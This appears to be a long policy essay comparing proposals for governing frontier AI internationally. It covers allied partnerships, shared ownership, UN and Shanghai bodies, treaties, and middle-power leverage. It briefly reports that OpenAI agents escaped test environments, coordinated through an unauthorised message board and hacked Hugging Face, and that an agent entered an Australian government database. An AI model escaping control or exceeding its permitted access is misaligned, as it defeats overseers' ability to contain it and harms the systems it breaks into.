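Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and AI companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter jet programme. In that programme, Lockheed Martin is the lead company and several allied governments help pay for development. Partners that pay more get more technology, more opportunities for subcontracts and earlier deliveries.

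The AI version would begin with a pilot. Governments would agree to buy the next generation of chips in advance, build a single large cluster and train one frontier model on it. If the pilot went well, they would invest more, and other frontier projects would eventually merge into the partnership. The cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect it.

Unlike the founders of MacAskill's project, the allies would have no vote. Belfield expects the American government to inform and consult them but make the decisions itself, because it would not risk being outvoted or deadlocked. Allies could complain, or leave and take their money and supplies with them. The possibility of their leaving might make the United States careful while it still needed Dutch machines and Japanese materials. A partner that supplies nothing essential has little protection. Turkey,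 for example, helped pay for the F-35 and made parts for it, but the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defences.

Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, using his own judgement rather than measurements. He ranks an allied partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. He ranks a purely American project first for security and private companies first for feasibility.

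His best argument for the partnership is that it would reduce fear of a surprise attack. A rival might fear that one national leader could secretly decide to use advanced AI against it. Such a plan would be much harder to keep secret if several governments and companies had to take part. The partnership would also have to tell its members about coming training runs, and could pass some of that information to China. This would reassure China about a sudden attack, but not about slowly falling under the power of a united Western bloc.

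### Sharing through the stock market

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership of AGI companies without creating a new international body. Ordinary companies would continue developing AGI, and anyone in the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares in them. The government of the country where a company is based would set safety rules and promise not to seize the company or force foreign owners to sell. There could be one such company or several.

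Different classes of share could separate money from control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while citizens of countries that had accepted common rules for responsible AI could buy shares with 10 votes each. A few important parties might hold shares with 1,000 votes each.

The open global investment model is attractive mainly because it would require so little change. Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo", and courts and investors already understand how it works. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary of the debate, estimates that the model would take months to set up, compared with years for a treaty-based project. Bostrom also hopes that foreign elites with money in an American company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

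Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a project run by the American government alone. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. When a fraction *p* of humanity owns something equally and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's people, so a project they owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom guesses that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal but still extremely unequal.

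MacAskill's plan does better by the same measure. If each country's stake belonged equally to its citizens, the coefficient would be roughly 0.80 before anyone bought the remaining 23%, and about 0.85 if a tiny group of investors bought all of it. Most of the improvement comes from the 10% that the plan reserves, free of charge, for countries in good standing. Under open investment, a poor country with no savings would own nothing unless a charity or a richer government bought shares for it.

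Owning shares also gives limited protection against domination. Brazil's pension funds could buy stock in an American AI company and earn good dividends, but the American government could still forbid the company to sell Brazil its best models, even if it had promised not to seize shares. Algon reports doubts about whether the United States could make even that promise credible, and Bostrom's reply that worldwide demand for American bonds shows how much investors still trust the country. But investors have never had to trust it with anything as valuable as AGI at stake.

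Other critics say that the model does not by itself address misuse or AI that escapes control, and that it would enrich people who had taken reckless risks to build AGI. Bostrom answers that governments can add safety rules and higher taxes. He describes the model as a temporary arrangement and says he is not proposing it out of strong conviction.

### Whether the United States would agree

The United States would have to give up sole control of a technology in which it leads, and MacAskill lists reasons for it to agree. Allies could share costs, which he thinks may reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade. They could also guarantee supplies of chips and chipmaking machines, and foreign researchers might be more willing to work for a shared project than for an American monopoly. If these reasons failed to persuade the United States, allies could threaten to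 withhold machines, close their markets or start a rival project. He suggests that a few democracies agree on their terms before approaching the United States, much as the Europeans negotiated with it as a bloc over Intelsat.

He admits that many of the threats are far outside anything governments would consider today. The threats would be more believable if leaders thought AI was about to improve itself explosively, since a country left out might then lose all its power. But American leaders who believed this would also see more value in keeping the technology to themselves and more danger in waiting for eight other governments, which could make them less willing to share it.

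Companies, which own most of the hardware, would also have to agree. The plan would turn some of them from independent developers into contractors and leave others without a contract. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation would cost trillions of dollars or end in years of lawsuits, so he wants companies to profit from the partnership.

A joint project would also be slow. The first Intelsat agreements took two years, even though few parties were involved and the United States was eager to finish, and the permanent ones took four. Negotiations that long would take several times the seven-month American lead. After that, six governments would have to agree before the project released a model. MacAskill fears that this could let competitors overtake the project, or lead to incompetent decisions that end with people losing control of AI. Hiring companies to do the technical work, as Intelsat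 did, would help with engineering but not with disagreements among governments.

MacAskill has become less sure of the idea, and Forethought describes the plan as part of a line of research he doesn't intend to continue. He still leaned towards an international project when he published the plan, but he now expects a smaller leap from AI that improves its own software, and thinks it more likely than before that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. Both changes weaken the case for concentrating development in one place, and concentration of power is one of his main worries.

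Governments have shown more interest in overseeing AI companies than in owning one together. In June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme could grow into Belfield's partnership more easily than into MacAskill's, because it need not give any ally a vote. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international body to oversee it.

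## The view that every country should have a say, through the UN or a new world body

Supporters of universal governance object to any plan in which a few governments decide and everyone else complies. The nine founding countries of MacAskill's project contain about 9% of humanity, and the council in the MIRI draft has two members. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying in July that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

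In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### The argument from representation

The moral case rests on what philosophers call the all-affected principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. If a company in California releases a model that can find flaws in banking software, it exposes banks in Nairobi to attack, but Kenyans cannot vote for the officials who regulate the company.

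Taken literally, the principle would give borrowers all over the world a vote on the American central bank's interest rates, because its decisions affect them. Hardly anyone thinks they should have one, so supporters need to show that AI is different. They can argue that the harm could be far greater and impossible to reverse, and that Kenya has few other ways to protect itself. Both claims are more convincing if AI soon becomes much more powerful than if it spreads slowly, as earlier software did.

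There is also a practical case for giving every country a say, because enforcing rules on frontier AI would require help from countries that do not build it. Some of them host data centres, and others lie on routes used to smuggle chips into China. Their governments have more reason to enforce rules they helped to write.

Few countries have helped shape international AI rules so far. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024; Chinese edition *治理人工智能，助力造福人类*) examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none. Okolo and Raji object that countries of the "Global Majority", where most of the world's people live, end up following such frameworks anyway.

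"A say" can mean the right to speak, to vote, or to block a decision. The right to speak does not by itself prevent domination, because a government that has to listen to Kenya but can then do as it likes still has arbitrary power in Pettit's sense.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has created two bodies for AI, and both give countries only a right to speak. The UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), the Russian text of resolution 79/325, sets out how they work.

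The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General chose candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two may share a nationality, so Americans can hold at most 5% of the seats, although the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022. The panel publishes a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, along with shorter briefs. It must be "non-prescriptive", so it can report that a kind of model is dangerous but can't tell governments to ban it.

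The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is expected to meet in New York in 2027. At each meeting, the panel presents its findings and the chairs summarise the discussion. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that none of the UN's current work on AI can lead to binding law.

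The panel may still be useful to governments that have no experts of their own. In September, it published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and, about two months earlier, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Without that account, a ministry in a small country would have had to rely on news reports and OpenAI's own statements. But the panel has no right to inspect a company's systems, so it will know only what developers disclose about their most advanced unreleased models.

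Both bodies also exclude military AI, so they cannot deal directly with the most discussed route to dominance. The United States still opposed the panel. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China has founded a separate institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Iran, Vietnam and others signed later that month. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by China's state news agency, put the number of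 founding members at 38 by 9 November.

China presents the organisation as an answer to American dominance. At the conference that opened the next day, Xi said AI should not be a solo performance by one country, according to China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026). China says that governments are equal sovereigns, that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, and that poorer countries need access to AI as much as protection from it. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a governance initiative Xi proposed in 2023.

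Under the agreement, which Magliveras reviews article by article, any state can apply to join, but a Council on which every member sits must approve the application. The Council elects a chairperson and decides by consensus if it can. If it cannot, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members present.

With 38 members, the Council could meet with 26 present, and 18 members, fewer than half of the total, could then pass a decision (two-thirds of 26, rounded up). If all 38 attended and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, and China would need 12 allies to block it. China formally has no more power than Togo, whereas the United States started with a majority of the votes in Intelsat.

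China could have much more influence at the beginning. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, and China was the first to do so. With three members, two could hold a meeting. Both would have to agree on any decision, because two-thirds of two votes is more than one, although Magliveras says a single vote would be enough. China and one partner could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before the other signatories had joined. Later members would need a two-thirds majority to change them if China objected.

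Members pay yearly contributions based on the system used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes plus another for the poorest. The organisation may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work. It can also earn revenue from joint projects. Members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

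The agreement requires little else of its members. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), another report by the state news agency, lists three areas of work: training and technical help for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and support for the UN's role. It adds that joining will not stop countries from working with others or put "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Xi also pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, or 1,000 a year for the whole developing world.

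The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and its published terms do not let members inspect Chinese laboratories or object to Chinese models. Brazil will have an equal vote on the organisation's budget and projects, but not on what DeepSeek builds or how the Chinese army uses it.

### Whether it serves Chinese influence

CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) collects several experts' views on whose interests the organisation serves. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues that China could gain influence without controlling any votes, because institutions train officials, set technical standards and build networks that gradually change what governments regard as normal. He expects China to use the organisation to spread the idea that each state may control information as it likes, and thinks members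 could then promote that idea in more influential forums.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, writes that, on present evidence, the organisation mostly gathers under one name the AI projects China was already running with individual countries. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through documents. The organisation would also give China a regular group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

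Both accounts are plausible, and neither means the members have been fooled. Blablová points out that American policy has been confusing and has changed quickly, as with the short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, so China may look like the more predictable supplier. Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members, now need American licences for advanced chips, so a second supplier is worth having even if it has its own motives.

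China would have less of a hold over its partners if they downloaded its models than if they used a service running on Chinese servers. The economist Alicia García Herrero, another of the experts, thinks China aims to make its open-weight models, which anyone can download, the global default. She doubts that the strategy pays, because companies that give their models away can charge little for them and may run short of money to keep up with American rivals.

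Caster's criticism also applies to the UN, because giving every government a seat does not give every person a say. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with over 1.4 billion. Iranians and Belarusians have little control over the officials who speak for them in either institution. An agreement among governments could protect a country from foreign domination while helping its rulers use AI against its citizens. It helps somewhat to let campaigners and researchers take part, as the UN's Dialogue does, because they can describe abuses that their governments would leave out.

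### The European convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires governments to ensure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. Each country can decide whether to apply these duties directly to companies or address companies' use of AI in another way. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

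Council of Europe members negotiated the treaty with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan but no African countries. States that did not help draft the treaty can join only after it takes effect, and only if every existing party agrees. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. According to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed by August 2026, and none had ratified.

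The convention requires much more of governments than the Shanghai agreement does, which may partly explain why they have been slower to commit to it. The four arrangements compare as follows.

| | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can require of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Experts agree on reports | Nothing |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies and civil society | Chairs summarise the talks | Nothing |
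| Shanghai organisation | 38 founding members | Consensus, or two-thirds of those voting | Mainly yearly contributions |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, none by August 2026 | Meetings of the parties | Human rights protections, with exemptions for security |

### The proposals of September 2026

At the UN in September, several governments asked for stronger measures. Finland and Norway led the declaration by 21 national leaders and the European Commission on testing and overseeing frontier AI. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a call for binding government oversight in place of self-regulation by companies. Singapore signed the declaration and then proposed a treaty at the General Assembly.

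In a speech on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He thought it was too late to halt AI development because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before companies release a model, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's telecommunications agency as examples. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

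Balakrishnan compared such rules to traffic lights, which drivers understand the same way in Beijing and New York. The comparison fits technical standards because, as with traffic lights, everyone gains when everyone follows them. It fits limits on AI capabilities less well, because a country that ignored a limit while its rivals kept to it could gain an advantage over them.

Three days earlier, the Security Council had held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. France, which held the presidency, called the meeting and argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government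 database of health statistics.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation says the United States and China took opposite positions at the meeting.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state. To do so, it needs nine votes from its 15 members and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. In 2004, it used this power to order every country to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could give a similar order about dangerous AI models, and the United States and China might both support it.

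A world body in which the superpowers hold vetoes would help against terrorism but not against domination. Countries such as Kenya and Brazil would have to obey orders they could not block, while either superpower could veto any order that restrained its own AI. The MIRI draft gives two countries a veto, and five have one on the UN Security Council.

### How a framework convention gains binding rules

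Singapore's proposal for a *framework convention* avoids the Security Council. In this kind of treaty, governments first agree on a goal, some principles and a duty to share information. They also set up regular meetings, usually supported by a small permanent staff and scientific advisers, where they negotiate stricter agreements called *protocols*. Each protocol is a separate treaty with specific obligations that bind only the countries that ratify it.

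The treaties on the ozone layer are the most successful example. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to research and cooperation but set no limits on the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol added limits in September 1987. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. Since 1990, its members have been able to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new limits bind all members without further ratification.

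This voting rule gives poorer countries the power to block decisions, which none of the new AI institutions gives them over the countries that build frontier AI. If an AI protocol used it, neither richer nor poorer countries could tighten a limit on training compute if most of the other group objected.

The climate treaties have gone less well. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The convention's members have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they decide almost everything by consensus, and a few determined countries can hold up the rest.

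AI resembles the ozone problem in that a few companies make the dangerous product. But chemical companies could develop substitutes and profit from selling them, whereas nobody has a harmless substitute for the most capable AI. Governments could also agree more easily on the danger to the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica two months after the Vienna Convention, and by the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol, ground measurements there had begun to support the case that the chemicals were responsible.

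Even the pace of the ozone treaties would be slow for AI. The protocol came 30 months after the convention and took effect another 15 months later. If governments signed an AI convention at the end of 2027, the same pace would produce a protocol in mid-2030 and binding limits in late 2031. Such a treaty could help govern AI in the 2030s, but it would come years too late to address the swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears could take over the internet in 2027.

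Governments could save time by negotiating a first protocol alongside the convention, and they could also start with narrower subjects. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) argues for cooperating on one domain of AI at a time, because a single broad agreement on principles leaves the practical questions open. For instance, a protocol on reporting serious incidents would not require countries to agree on how powerful AI should become, and it could give every country the kind of reporting channel that the United States and China have arranged between themselves.

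### A treaty without the United States

American refusal to take part is the most serious obstacle. Other governments can open an AI convention for signature without American consent, but a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the leading AI developers are American.

The United States has understandable reasons to stay out. It has the most to lose from any limit on frontier AI, and a vote for every country would give governments that censor their citizens a say over American companies. It might also doubt that China would comply. These objections are weaker for a protocol on incidents, because Washington would learn about failures in other countries' systems as well as revealing failures in American ones.

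Treaty drafters can reassure a reluctant country by delaying the rules until enough others have joined. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. An AI protocol could set its threshold by share of compute. Based on shares since 2022, a two-thirds threshold would prevent the protocol from taking effect without the United States, because all other countries account for only 28%. But it could take effect without China, because all other countries account for 90%. To avoid being bound when China was not, the United States would have to insist on a threshold above 90%, which would in effect give both the United States and China a veto over whether the protocol took effect.

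Supporters of universal governance have to choose between a treaty that the two powers can block and one that may not include them. The first might eventually restrain those powers, but only on terms they accept. The second could start sooner, and its members could share information on incidents, test models together and stop companies from selling AI that failed the tests. American companies would have to comply to sell in those countries, as they do with many European rules, but a model that a company never sold abroad would escape the tests. If Washington threatened to cut off the members' supply of chips, their ability to keep these rules would depend on what they could withhold in return.

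## The view that countries without frontier AI should build their own bargaining power

Supporters of this view argue that a country gets fair terms for AI only if it can refuse unfair ones. Most countries now have little to withhold, so supporters want them to build bargaining power before they negotiate over anything else. They mostly have middle powers in mind, because those countries are rich or large enough to own something the leaders in AI need.

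Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), gave the best-known version of the argument in *Davos 2026*, a January speech to the World Economic Forum. He said that when middle powers negotiate one at a time with a dominant country, they "compete with each other to be the most accommodating" and end up with "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant countries and the companies with the largest data centres.

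Five months later, the US government gave them a new reason to worry. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including those working legally in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers abroad got Fable back on 1 July. The United States had previously applied export controls to chips and model weights, but never to the use of a model running on a company's own servers.

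Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the episode was a "red herring" because Americans had lost Fable too. He is right that Washington did not favour its own market. But unlike Americans, Fable's customers in France and Brazil do not elect the government that made the decision.

### Why a fallback improves a deal

A simple bargaining model shows what a country can do about this. Suppose a deal between Brazil and an American AI supplier is worth 100 in total. Without the deal, Brazil gets nothing and the supplier earns 40 elsewhere. If they split the gain from agreeing (60) equally, Brazil gets 30 and the supplier 70. In general, Brazil gets

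(*V* + *b* − *s*) ÷ 2,

where *V* is the value of the deal, *b* is what Brazil would have without it and *s* is what the supplier would have.

Brazil can get 40 instead of 30 by raising its own fallback to 20, perhaps with a domestic or open-weight model. It can get the same result by lowering the supplier's fallback to 20, for instance by agreeing with other customers to walk away together. Real negotiators rarely split gains equally, but either change would usually help the weaker side.

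### What the leaders need from other countries

The strongest leverage comes from the chip industry. ASML's most advanced machines use mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use, and South Korean firms make most of the high-speed memory in AI chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht sketched a trade in which these countries would keep supplying only the United States and its partners, and in return could buy some of the finished chips.

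However, cutting off supplies would take effect slowly. Chip factories could keep running on the machines they already own until they needed parts or servicing, whereas an American order can cut off access to a model in days. Stopping ASML's exports would also hurt Taiwan's factories before it hurt any American AI company. And the United States could retaliate against ASML directly, because the company makes its machines' light sources in San Diego.

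Energy and land may become more valuable as data centres grow. Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030 and may give middle powers their greatest leverage. Data centres need less electricity in cool climates, such as those of Canada, Sweden and Finland. Leicht proposes "compute for access", in which a country offers sites and power for data centres and the AI company guarantees that country's market the same models that American customers get. He thinks a country would have to get about a gigawatt running in one to two years to interest a leading company.

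Access to a large market is another source of leverage, but AI companies may be able to satisfy foreign regulators cheaply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) summarises the argument. When the European Union passed its data protection law, firms rebuilt their systems and then used the new versions everywhere. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model in every country and change only the paperwork. A rule that required changes to the model itself would have more influence abroad, although a company might respond by withholding the model from that market.

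Governments have the least control over talent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (November 2026) notes that researchers in Toronto and Montreal made many of the discoveries behind modern AI, but American companies hired them and bought their firms. That flow may be weakening. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford data showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

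### National and regional programmes

Canada has chosen to build some AI capacity of its own. It published a national strategy in June 2026 and in October announced that it was buying a stake in Cohere, a Toronto company that makes models for businesses and governments, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the public effort is small. Meta plans to spend C$13 billion on one data centre in Alberta, while the government has committed C$2 billion to computing power for the whole country.

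A programme of this size can still be useful if its aims are modest. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries could control where models run, who sees the data and how public bodies use AI, but could not train frontier models, because the cost of training them grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. *Sovereign AI* (2025) similarly recommends that India develop models for particular public needs rather than try to match the best general-purpose ones.

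Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years and three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to make a serious attempt at building frontier AI. The European Union's seven planned gigafactories would hold 700,000 chips at their minimum size, less than a quarter as many, and many customers would share them. He thinks waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost.

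Governments that buy "sovereign" AI services may still depend on foreign companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) examines how AI companies sell "sovereign" clouds and models as a service. A data centre in Berlin may keep German records in Germany, but if an American company runs it and supplies its models, a US government order could still interrupt the service.

### Coalitions after Davos

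Carney called his approach "variable geometry", meaning that different groups of countries work together on different problems. Canada has since signed a series of AI agreements. In February 2026 it started a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes the alliance as cooperation among trusted partners on advanced technologies. Finland agreed in April to explore joining. At a summit in Montreal on 30 October, Canada and the European Union launched a broader alliance. Their *Joint Statement* (Council of the EU, 2026) commits them to building more integrated supply chains in industries they choose together.

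The Paris declaration of 9 November went furthest on AI itself. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to set up a public collection of testing methods.

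These agreements could save a small country the cost of testing every model itself. They do little to improve its bargaining position, because no member has promised to withhold anything if the United States or China mistreats another member. Of the six governments in Paris, only the Dutch control a major bottleneck in chipmaking.

A reply to Leicht by guywj in the newsletter *The Future's Not Set* proposes the missing step, a coalition that would pool its members' control over bottlenecks and trade it for access to frontier AI. The coalition would require as much political commitment as a joint $500 billion project but much less money. But its members would have to resist side deals. If Washington offered Japan guaranteed access for leaving the coalition, Japan might do better by accepting, and the remaining members would have less to offer.

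### Open-weight models as a way out

A country can get a fallback much faster by downloading an open-weight model. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). If a Brazilian ministry had its own copy, nobody could switch it off remotely. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

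These models are good but still behind the best. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break through. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

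A country also needs chips to run its copy. If each parameter takes up half a byte, K3's weights fill 1.4 trillion bytes. An H100 holds 80 billion bytes, so loading one copy takes at least 18 of them, and serving a whole population takes many more. On the same assumption, Large 4 needs at least seven. Under the American rule of November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazilian buyers, so Brazil would still depend on American hardware even if open weights let it do without American models.

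The copy would also become outdated. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months on average, so a country that downloaded the best open model today and never got a newer one would be about 16 months behind in a year. To keep up, it would depend on Mistral or a Chinese company continuing to publish models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Leicht similarly doubted in *Import Imperatives* (February 2026) that China would keep releasing strong models once other countries relied on them.

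American companies face a version of this problem. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on 20 November 2026 that firms including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They warned that removing the models later would take years (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

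If companies with easy access to the best American models would need years to switch, a country that has built its public services on Chinese ones could need longer. An American ban might also put pressure on foreign firms. A Brazilian supplier to a federal contractor, for example, might have to give up either its Chinese model or the contract. A country can reduce these risks by designing software that can switch between models, and by keeping Mistral's models as an alternative to the Chinese ones.

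### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Middle powers can also use their own laws to set terms for AI companies, but few have done so. Schwab and colleagues examined the European Union and 19 countries and territories, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI. They recorded each relevant provision and noted when a full search found none. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

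The study covers four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions in binding law | 22% |
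| Documents that define general-purpose AI or an equivalent | 42 of 101 |

Only the European Union has binding, economy-wide rules in all four areas, and no other jurisdiction legally requires developers to test their models. South Korea comes closest, with binding duties to assess and manage risks. Chile and Nigeria had only bills and proposals, and South Africa had nothing that qualified after withdrawing its draft policy in April. Most of the binding duties elsewhere fall on organisations that use AI or distribute its output, such as Brazil's courts.

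The sample is not representative, and the study leaves out military AI. The four areas it covers are based partly on the European Union's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores best. Even so, the counts suggest that most middle powers have hardly tried to use access to their markets as leverage over developers. Schwab and colleagues argue that these countries could fill many of the gaps without waiting for an international agreement.

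### Whether middle powers overrate their leverage

Leicht doubts that more laws of this kind would help. According to Schwab and colleagues, he considers attempts to constrain frontier developers from abroad marginal at best and now counterproductive, because Washington treats control over American AI as a strategic necessity. In *Import Imperatives* he argues that middle powers lack the capital, chips and energy to build their own frontier models, and that even their most ambitious projects aim for the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier.

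He thinks national champions can make a country worse off. A government that has put a few hundred million into a domestic developer may ignore warning signs because it believes it is already dealing with the problem. It may also force its own offices and companies to use inferior tools so that the champion has customers.

Leicht's other objection is that the United States can retaliate in areas unrelated to AI. It could impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence with European countries that worry about Russia. He says Britain's technology agreement with the United States already ran into trouble after American negotiators brought in food safety standards.

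Leicht wants middle powers to import frontier AI and negotiate better terms for it, using data centres, chip equipment and advanced factories as leverage. A country can guard against price rises by keeping the ability to change suppliers, and against shortages by buying from data centres in several places. To prepare for a complete cutoff, it needs secure computers for its most sensitive work and a friendly developer such as Mistral to fall back on.

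His critics can reply that a country that imports AI can still lose access to it, which is the danger that worries it most. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable running in June, because Anthropic had to obey its own government. Leicht expects companies with valuable foreign data centres to lobby Washington for exemptions. This lobbying might succeed in a trade dispute, but probably not when American officials believe national security is at stake.

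Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that middle powers insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. It also recommends that they be willing to stop supplying chips to the United States and turn to China if Washington denies them the AI they need for their security.

That threat would be hard for the most important countries to carry out. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea control the bottlenecks in chipmaking, but they rely on American military protection. Brazil and Indonesia rely on it much less, but they control no comparable bottleneck. China would also struggle to replace American suppliers, because it is short of advanced chips itself.

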